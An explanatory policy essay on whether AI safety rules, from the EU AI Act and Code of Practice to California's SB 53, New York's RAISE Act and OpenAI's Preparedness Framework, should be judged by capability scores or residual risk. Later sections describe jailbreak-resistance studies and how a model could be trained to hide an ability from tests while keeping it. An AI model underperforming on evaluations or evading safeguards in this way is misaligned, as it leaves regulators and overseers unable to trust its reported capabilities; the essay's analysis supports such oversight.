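# Residual risk or capability scores: which outcome should AI rules be judged by?

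## What AI rules measure and what they ask developers to change

Governments and AI companies have written rules to keep advanced AI models from helping people cause mass harm, chiefly with biological or chemical weapons or through cyberattacks. Some are laws, including the European Union's AI Act and state statutes in California and New York. The voluntary ones are an EU code of practice and companies' own safety policies. Most of these rules rely on tests of what a model can do in a dangerous field. The result, called a capability score, rises as AI improves, whether the rules are good or bad, so it remains an open question which quantity a working rule should change.

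A hypothetical developer's new model answers 60% of the questions on a test of hazardous biology, up from 40% for its predecessor. The developer has also improved its safeguards, the measures it uses to stop or deter misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring use and banning accounts. Outside testers got past the old model's safeguards in an afternoon, but they need two weeks to get past the new model's. A legislator who voted for the state's AI law reads both results in the same report and asks whether the law is working.

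The rise in the biology test score from 40% to 60% does not show whether the public is safer. The developer ran the test with the safeguards off, so the stronger safeguards could not affect the result. Fewer people now get past the safeguards, but those who do have a more capable assistant. The public may be safer or less safe than before, depending on which change is larger, and neither number shows which is.

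### Why testers switch the safeguards off

A dangerous capability test measures how much a model could contribute to a harmful task if it cooperated fully. Some tests are sets of questions with known answers. In others, the model completes a task, specialists probe it by hand, or volunteers attempt a task with and without its help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, describes biology tests that domain experts wrote to cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release. The tests include practical matters such as troubleshooting laboratory processes. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the policy covers and decides in advance what score would suggest danger. If it needs more evidence, it can order slower work, including wet-lab studies and trials by outside evaluators.

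Refusals would distort capability scores, because a model that can answer a question but refuses gets the same score as one that can't answer it. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at the highest system settings and with the best supporting software it can find. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code of practice that covers the most advanced models, similarly requires developers to give their evaluation teams the version with the fewest safeguards and enough engineering support to spot refusals that artificially lowered a score.

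The other reason is that attackers can get around refusals. They find wordings that the model doesn't refuse, and if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, they can retrain it until it stops refusing. The EU chapter therefore requires testers to elicit at least as much capability from a model as the relevant misusers could. OpenAI's policy calls for retraining the model during testing if the company plans to release the weights. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

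All this suits a test meant to show how strong the safeguards need to be. A fire engineer deciding how many sprinklers a warehouse needs would ask how the goods burn without any, but wouldn't use the answer to judge how well the sprinklers work.

### From trigger to final harm

Four terms describe the path from a rule to its purpose. The *trigger* is the fact that brings a duty into force, such as the amount of computing power used in training or a capability threshold, which is a level of capability at which a law or company policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. An *output* is what the developer does in response, such as publishing a report, adding a filter or delaying a release. *Final harm* is the deaths and damage that the rule is meant to prevent. An *intermediate outcome* is a measurable quantity, between the developer's actions and the final harm, that stands in for the harm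 because the harm is too rare to count.

In the imagined case, the score of 60% may well be a trigger. The new filters and the published report are outputs. The two weeks that testers now need are evidence about an intermediate outcome. The final harm would be an attack, and none has happened.

Severe harm may not occur for a long time, with or without the law. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose, for illustration, that such an event has a 1% chance of occurring in any year and that a law cuts the chance to 0.5%. The probability of seeing no event over ten years is about 90% without the law and about 95% with it. Because ten years without an event is likely either way, a legislator would learn almost nothing from it about the law, even though the law had halved the annual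 risk.

Outputs are easy to count and show whether a company complied, but a developer can publish two hundred pages and still run a filter that an unskilled but persistent user can bypass. The choice of intermediate outcome therefore matters, and there are three serious candidates. The first is residual risk, the expected harm that remains with the safeguards in place, which is roughly the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. The second is access, meaning who can reach a dangerous capability, whether a few vetted laboratories or anyone with an internet connection. The third is the time between a capability's first appearance and the day adequate mitigations are in place, including defences outside the model such as software patches and the screening of DNA orders.

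### OpenAI's policy: a threshold, then a judgement on safeguards

Company policies came before most of the law, and their basic design has two steps. The developer first checks whether a model has crossed an *enabling* capability threshold, the point at which it could enable someone to do serious harm if nothing prevented it. If it has, the developer then assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient.

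OpenAI's framework has two threshold levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it can give meaningful help to a "novice" (someone with a basic technical background) in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to equipment, it can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. The test results go into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, decides whether the model has reached a threshold.

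The second step has its own document, the Safeguards Report. OpenAI notes that this pairing parallels Anthropic's policy. The report lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work, and assesses the "residual risk" of the release. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate. At High, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. At Critical, they must also do so during development, and under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what would meet that standard.

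OpenAI writes in its list of changes for this version that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". Under this policy, developers must lower residual risk or keep it low, and a higher biology score is not a sign of failure. To show that the risk is low enough, they can argue that a malicious user cannot extract the capability, that monitoring will catch the user before the harm grows too large, or that the people with access are not the kind who would attack. The last argument treats control over access as a way to lower residual risk.

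The word "sufficiently" is a problem because no figure defines it, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the panel's advice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the missing level of assurance and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". That seems a fair criticism of how far an outsider could hold OpenAI to a result, but it does not apply to the framework's structure, which separates the trigger from the quantity to be reduced.

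A real case in cybersecurity tested this structure in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's response to that finding and to a recent security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. It had also widened its monitoring, which used computing power equal to roughly a fifth of the amount being monitored. By 1 September, the company was sure that Astra had Critical capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, if suitably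 equipped, can find previously unknown security holes and develop attacks on them, even in a wide range of well-defended systems and without a human directing each stage.

Astra is a real case of the legislator's puzzle. It passed a capability threshold that no earlier OpenAI model had reached, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards too. Crossing the threshold shows that the framework's trigger worked. To learn whether the framework made anyone safer, one would need to know how much harm a determined attacker could still do with the released model. The two-week pause and the use of a fifth of the computing power for monitoring are outputs of the framework, and they don't measure that harm.

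The 2025 framework was therefore still in use in September 2026, though OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's current approach from research to release, listing sandboxed environments, alignment tests, monitoring and safeguards that block misuse.

### The EU Code of Practice: an acceptance decision and a loop

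The European Commission published the final Code in July 2025. Signing and following it is a recognised way for companies to meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models on the market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The experts who chaired the drafting doubt that this threshold will remain suitable. In a statement accompanying the chapter, they said they wrote the chapter with 5 to 15 companies in mind, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years.

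Commitment 1 obliges each signatory to adopt a framework for managing systemic risk, and Measure 1.2 lays out the full assessment in four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks that the model creates.
2. Analyse each of them.
3. Determine whether they are acceptable.
4. If they are not, put mitigations in place and reassess, starting again from step 1.

Under Measure 4.2 of Commitment 4, a signatory may continue developing, offering or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it, or withdraw it from the market, as necessary, then add mitigations and assess the risks again.

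Measure 4.1 governs what "acceptable" means. The signatory defines risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The tiers must be based on model capabilities and may also use estimates of risk. Companies may use other criteria for some lesser risks, but they must use tiers for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own tolerance for risk but cannot adjust it when a launch is near, because they have to write it down beforehand.

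The Code sorts models into tiers by capability, but its loop of mitigation and reassessment indicates that it aims to reduce expected harm rather than to keep capability low. If the new biology model lands in a tier that calls for more protection and the developer adds filters, the model stays in that tier on reassessment because the filters have not made the underlying model less capable. The estimate of harm with the filters running can change, however. Other provisions fit this reading. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4) and test their safeguards under attack (Appendix 3.3). Measure 7.3 requires them to give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, a comparison between the risk with mitigations in place and the risk with the model's abilities fully drawn out. This in effect compares residual risk with unmitigated risk, the expected harm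 if the model were available with no safeguards, although the chapter uses neither term.

Imprecision is a weakness here too, because Measure 3.4 accepts a purely verbal estimate such as "moderate" or "critical". A company could repeat the process and report only that its risk had gone from "critical" to "moderate". The Code requires a safety margin, which is meant to compensate for this. Signatories must allow for later gains in capability, tests that understate what a model can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. Signatories again decide how wide the margin should be.

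Measure 1.1 requires signatories to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify it. They must also outline which mitigations each tier will require and, in a later report, describe the new mitigations they plan for the next six months' models. A regulator could compare the estimate with these plans to assess whether the mitigations will be ready before the capability is, but the chapter does not require a date for the mitigations. Measure 4.2 still gives companies a reason to start before they reach the new tier, because it applies when a risk will foreseeably soon be unacceptable.

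The Code addresses access to models in several separate places. Its examples of mitigations include limiting a model to vetted users and gradually extending access to more people. The duty to protect a model against theft ends if a more capable model is already open for anyone to download, since a thief would then gain little.

The Code also uses capability scores to help decide how much scrutiny a model gets, though the scrutiny itself depends on other things. A developer can skip some of the work, including outside evaluation, by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The imagined biology model would probably fail this condition because of its 60% score.

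According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling a model, start on 2 August 2026. Signing the Code remains optional, and a company may show compliance by other means.

### Where the AI Act says "residual risk"

Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act uses the term "residual risk". It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to bring both the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk to an acceptable level. In order of preference, providers should design a risk out where technically feasible, control what they cannot eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training.

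This is close to what the legislator would want, but it applies to other products. The Act's "high-risk" category covers uses and products such as recruitment software, credit scoring and medical devices. A general-purpose model does not fall into it just because it could help someone make a pathogen. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

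### California and New York: publish a framework and keep to it

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bases its duties on computing power and revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the main obligations fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law targets "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This covers expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, but excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

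Each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, applies mitigations based on assessment results, and reviews before release whether those mitigations are adequate. This covers both steps of the company policies. The statute sets no standard of its own for adequacy, though it also requires a summary of the developer's risk assessments with each new model. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill calls the approach "very light-touch", with transparency as the means to safety.

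SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so each company chooses the quantity it is judged by. Under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a promise to bring residual risk below some level enforceable. A company can reduce its exposure to penalties by promising less, and any developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

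New York's legislature first passed a firmer rule. Its June 2025 bill barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is a condition on risk itself. Governor Kathy Hochul objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and agreed changes with the legislature that brought the text into line with California's. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the earlier article, including its condition on release, with framework duties that nearly copy SB 53.

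The remaining differences are mostly about enforcement. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each item. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. These deadlines start only after an incident, so they have little to do with how soon mitigations follow a new capability. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services is more promising for measurement. It can make rules and must publish a yearly report from 2028. The report must cover incidents in aggregate and may include anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of these models. The office could therefore publish figures on how well safeguards hold up, but it is not required to.

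Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both state laws also face federal opposition. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

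### The rules side by side

The last column of the table gives the quantity that compliance should change. The entries for the two state laws are partly inferences, since neither statute sets a required level for any quantity.

| Rule | Trigger | Required action | Quantity meant to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Training compute above 10^25 operations; then the company's own capability tiers | Assess, mitigate and reassess until the risk is acceptable; forecast when the next tier will arrive | Risk with mitigations in place (residual risk in all but name) |
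| EU AI Act, Article 9(5) | A high-risk use or product | Design out or control each risk; inform users | Residual risk, by name |
| California SB 53 | Compute above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million; then the company's own thresholds | Publish a framework, follow it, summarise risk assessments | Public knowledge of how the company manages risk; residual risk only as far as its framework promises |
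| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, in more detail and with faster incident reports | As in California |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High or Critical capability | Show that safeguards suffice before release; at Critical, during development too | Residual risk of severe harm |

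## Why capability scores are a poor measure of a rule's success, and when they are a fair one

None of the rules in the table requires a model's capability to fall, and the case against judging them by capability scores starts there:

1. Most AI rules do not try to lower capability.
2. Capability scores rise for reasons that the rules do not touch.
3. A score taken with the safeguards off cannot register a better safeguard.
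4. Risk can therefore fall while scores rise, and it can rise while scores stand still.

If all four statements hold, a legislator who sees a model's biology score rise from 40% to 60% has learned about the model but not whether the law is working. The statements hold for most rules now in force. For the exceptions, a capability score can be a fair measure.

### Rules and decisions that act on capability

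*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses "risk mitigation" for measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. These include making a model less capable, adding a filter, and checking who the users are. Developers have a reason to prefer the filter, because they can keep selling the capability.

A bill in the US Congress is an exception because it would restrict AI capabilities themselves. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to outlaw "artificial superintelligence", which they define by what a system can do. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced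 AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and the agency would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. A capability score would be close to a direct measure of this law's success. If the agency ordered a developer to remove a model's ability to attack computer networks and the model still scored as well on tests of that ability, the order would have failed. The bill is still only a proposal, and Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

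In November 2026, Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, chose to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His two main reasons were to improve the security around the model's parameters and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capability should advance more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

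Delaying one training run by six weeks may postpone dangerous capabilities very little, because research continues in the meantime. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median postponement of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Amodei's other proposal, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, would cause a longer delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would delay it by 37 days. All these figures depend on the assumptions of a model of future progress.

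A rule that slows development changes the date on which a score appears. If a model reaches 70% in April when everyone expected it in March, the evidence for the rule is the one-month delay rather than the score. To judge such a rule, a regulator would have to compare that date with a forecast of when the score would have appeared without the rule, and the forecast would be too imprecise to detect a shift of two or three days. A six-week delay could still be valuable if Anthropic uses it to make its model harder to steal, but a biology test would not measure that improvement. Rules that target the pace of development may become more common. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

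A stronger exception comes from changing what a model learns. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed hazardous biology from the training data of open-weight models to see whether the models would stay ignorant of it under attack. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words), and varied the filtering. The filter first selected documents that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words. This flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The strict version dropped every flagged document. In a gentler version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

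The filtered models scored poorly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then retrained the models on hazardous text, as an attacker might. The models still substantially resisted this retraining after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas attackers could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

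Here the test score is a fair measure under the right conditions, because the safeguard is a gap in the model's knowledge, which a tester cannot switch off. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so a test without such a tool would make filtering look more protective than it is. No defence the team tried withstood an attacker who combined retraining with supplied documents. The models were also small, and the team did not train them to compete with the best of their size. Filtering may also become less protective over time. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents could help people retrain specialised biology models on the data their developers had left out.

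### What makes a score rise

Scores rise because developers use more computing power, better data and better training methods, and none of the rules in force limits these. The laws use computing power only to decide which developers have duties. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that most efforts to regulate advanced AI assume capability comes from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more work on a problem when answering. A model can therefore become more capable in a way that the legal thresholds were not designed to measure.

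A law might still hold scores down indirectly, if risk assessments take time and money that a developer would have spent on research. This effect would be hard to detect. Developers sell the same models in states with and without such laws, so there is no comparison group, and researchers can only guess what a model would have scored without the law.

A capability score measured with the safeguards off cannot reflect a better safeguard, unless that safeguard is filtered training data. A developer could publish a second score measured with every safeguard on, but it would overstate how well they work. The test includes each question only once, in plain words, while an attacker rephrases and tries again. A model might refuse every question on the test and still answer someone who spends an afternoon trying.

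### How risk and scores come apart

Risk can fall even as the score rises. Suppose, to use invented numbers for the imagined biology model, that full help from the old model gave an attacker a 1% chance of success and full help from the new one gives a 2% chance. Suppose also that half of all attackers got past the old safeguards but only a tenth get past the new ones. The chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards and succeeds then drops from 0.5% to 0.2%. If a quarter of attackers got past the new safeguards, the chance would stay at 0.5%, because the better safeguards would only offset the more capable model.

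Risk can also rise suddenly without changing a model's score on a test run with its safeguards off. Someone might steal the model's parameters or publish a universal jailbreak, which is a reusable way past its safeguards that works on most harmful requests in a field. The developer might also drop a filter that annoys paying customers.

Capability scores were a weak predictor of resistance to attack in a competition that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran with the company Gray Swan AI. Participants attacked models in many different situations. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), the institute's Xander Davies compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. The R² was 0.097, which means that GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies said that people in his field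 once thought more capable models might resist attacks better, since they should be better at recognising harmful requests.

An R² of 0.097 means that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for just under a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, so more capable models tended to resist attacks a little better. Davies attributed the large gains elsewhere, such as a rise from ten minutes to over seven hours in the time his team needed to break a model, to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards.

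The figure supports only the narrow conclusion that a model's general capability gives little idea of how hard it is to misuse, not that capability has no effect. GPQA, which Davies called flawed, measures general scientific ability rather than dangerous capability. The competition also covered many situations, while developers concentrate their strongest safeguards on a few, such as biological misuse. Comparing models also can't separate the effect of capability from the effects of other factors. If the companies with the most capable models also spend the most on safeguards, even the slight upward trend overstates what capability does by itself. Resistance is also only one part of risk, because a model that is as easy to break as its predecessor but more useful once broken is more dangerous.

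### From a test score to laboratory work

A capability score is a poor guide to the harm people could do with a model, even one with every safeguard removed. That unmitigated risk depends on uplift, which is how much access to the model raises an attacker's chance of success, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure it. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory work.

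The research group Active Site tried to find out that summer with a randomised trial of 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block hazardous biology. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

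Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded and 55.3% of those without did, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

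The trial shows a wide gap between beating 94% of experts on a test and helping a novice in a laboratory, but it does not prove that the models gave no uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% on the core sequence, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For beginners using mid-2025 models, the results make a very large effect unlikely, but the effect could still be anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit.

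Part of the gap came from the users. Experts write test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the models also contributed to the gap. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from a task in which participants had to choose DNA fragments and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right fragments. Many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so the hands-on work was less of a barrier than it had seemed. The models had often given incorrect advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

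A fixed formula for converting capability scores into risk is unreliable because the relationship between them changes with the models and the task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so a novice's inexperience in the lab is weak protection.

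Even uplift in a laboratory is an imperfect measure of expected harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged what it would mean if models made novices five times as successful in a future repeat of the trial. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a judgement, but it makes sense that the likelihood of an outbreak would not rise in proportion to novices' success, since an attacker must also have materials and a motive, and avoid getting caught.

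### The case for scores

Scores are still by far the easiest of these quantities to obtain. A developer can run an automated test on every version of a model, before release and after each change. A human trial is so slow that newer models can come out before it ends. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 about two weeks before Active Site's trial finished. Human trials also take more work than most developers could do for every release. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), researchers invited over 7,000 people, vetted more than 2,000 who registered, and ended up with 527 usable teams to test whether one unreleased model gave more help with weapons than the internet did.

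A score taken with the safeguards off also measures what a model can do if they fail. Davies said his team had jailbroken every model it had tried, so such failures are worth planning for. If a model can't help with a dangerous task even with its safeguards off, an attacker gains little by bypassing them, which is an assurance the safeguards themselves can't provide. A low score shows that the possible harm is limited, but only if the test covers the tasks that matter and the testers got the best performance they could from the model. These scores matter most for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, so a test without them comes close to measuring what the public has access to.

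Capability scores also give early warning, which is a good reason to use them as a trigger for safeguards. Models were outscoring virologists on written tests before the trial began, but the trial found no clear effect on novices in the laboratory. More than a year later, Rodriguez and colleagues found newer models avoiding mistakes that had held those novices back. A regulator who waits for a laboratory trial to show an effect will learn of the danger only when people can already exploit it. Acting on scores will put some safeguards in place before anyone needs them, which costs money and inconveniences legitimate researchers, but it leaves time to build them.

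### What would happen if low scores earned a reward

Scores are useful in these ways only while testers are trying to make them high. Suppose a law fined developers whenever their models' biology scores rose. The easiest response would be a weaker test, with fewer attempts, poorer supporting software and no serious effort to get past refusals. In Active Site's trial, people with four hours' training in using capable models got modest results from them, and 40% of these people never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. A company that wanted a low score could recruit similar testers and truthfully report their results.

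Rewarding a finding of "no significant uplift" would cause a similar problem, because small trials seldom find a significant effect of any size. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and that the trial involved no laboratory work, and it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. That is a reasonable way to report a small study. But if a rule had treated the lack of a significant result as a pass, the company would have had good reason to keep the study small.

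Developers could also produce models that do badly on tests but keep the ability being tested. Further training can teach a model to give evasive or wrong answers about viruses, and on an ordinary test it would look much like a model that had never learned the subject. Retraining would reveal the difference, because a model recovers suppressed knowledge far faster than it learns new material. A company could cause this problem without intending to deceive anyone. If it trains ten versions of a model and picks the one with the lowest biology score, it may pick the one whose knowledge is best suppressed. The Sanders–Casar bill partly covers this problem, because its definition of superintelligence includes a system that "can easily be modified" to match human abilities.

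Developers already have some of this incentive, because crossing a capability threshold costs them money. The EU Code also rewards low scores slightly, by treating a model more lightly if it scores no higher than one already assessed, which is one reason its rules on thorough testing matter so much. Using scores to measure a rule's success would extend the incentive from models near a threshold to every model. Amodei proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, as well as independent evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Lifland supports both ideas. Such testers would have less to gain from a low score, and those inside the company could see whether it had made a serious effort in its own tests.

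## Residual risk: what it is and how it is calculated

A regulator who wants to judge a rule by residual risk instead of capability scores needs a definition exact enough to put numbers into.

Residual and unmitigated risk are both amounts of expected harm, so a 1% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people counts as ten deaths. For a given kind of misuse, such as a novice trying to make a known pathogen, an analyst estimates the expected harm per year with the safeguards on (residual risk) and off (unmitigated risk). The analyst also needs to estimate the harm expected if the model did not exist, because people can attempt an attack without it.

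Older safety-critical industries also compare residual risk with the unmitigated level, which they call "inherent risk", as Ziosi and colleagues note.

In these terms, uplift is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. Perfect safeguards would bring it to zero, but residual risk would still equal the risk of a world without the model, and no developer can lower that by guarding its own product better. A limit on one developer therefore makes more sense as a limit on uplift. It should also be an absolute amount. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. (Whether "without the model" means a world with or without rival models is the question of marginal risk, a separate problem.)

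### From an attacker's time to a number

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could calculate residual risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. In this example, the attackers have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if someone spends more than two weeks on it.

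The method treats safeguards as a cost in time. An attacker who spends a week rewording refused requests, or setting up a new account after a ban, has lost a week of work on the weapon, and most attackers will give up sooner or later. The calculation has six steps:

1. Estimate the number of attempts per year, *a*, and the damage a successful attempt would do, *D*.
2. Estimate how long attackers keep going. The function *f(t)* describes how attempts are spread over different lengths of time *t*.
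3. Estimate the chance of success after time *t* with no model, *n(t)*.
4. Estimate the same chance with an unguarded model, *u(t)*, using the results of dangerous capability tests.
5. Measure the evasion cost, the time attackers lose in getting past the safeguards, by paying skilled testers to try.
6. Use the evasion cost to turn *u(t)* into *g(t)*, the chance of success with the guarded model.

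Experts use their judgement to supply the first three. The last step is the least obvious. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5% chance of success after three months of work with an unguarded model, and the safeguards add three months to that work. The attacker now needs six months to reach the same 0.5%. On a graph of success against time, that point moves right from three months to six, at the same height, and every other point on the curve moves in the same way.

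In symbols, an attacker who meets no resistance makes *Q* useful requests per month, so *r* requests take *r/Q* months. Getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E(r)* months. (In the paper *E(r)* is a spread of values, because some people find a way through sooner than others.) The guarded curve then follows from the unguarded one:

g(r/Q + E(r)) = u(r/Q)

With all three curves in hand, the analyst can write down the three levels of risk:

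Risk with no model = a × D × ∫ n(t) f(t) dt

Unmitigated risk = a × D × ∫ u(t) f(t) dt

Residual risk = a × D × ∫ g(t) f(t) dt

Remaining uplift = residual risk − risk with no model

Each integral is the average chance of success across attempts of different lengths, weighted by how common each length is. The paper prints the unguarded curve in its formula for the risk with no model. This must be a slip, because the accompanying text describes a world where nobody has deployed the assistant.

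### An invented example

Suppose attackers make 20 attempts per year. Half last three months, 30% last six months and 20% last a full year. With a model that has no safeguards, their chances of success are those shown below, and 0.1% for a month and a half of work. With safeguards, evasion takes as long as the work itself, so an attacker who gives up after six months has done only three months of work.

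| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success with no model | Success with unguarded model | Success with guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 6 months | 30% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 20% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Weighted average | | 0.34% | 1.85% | 0.60% |

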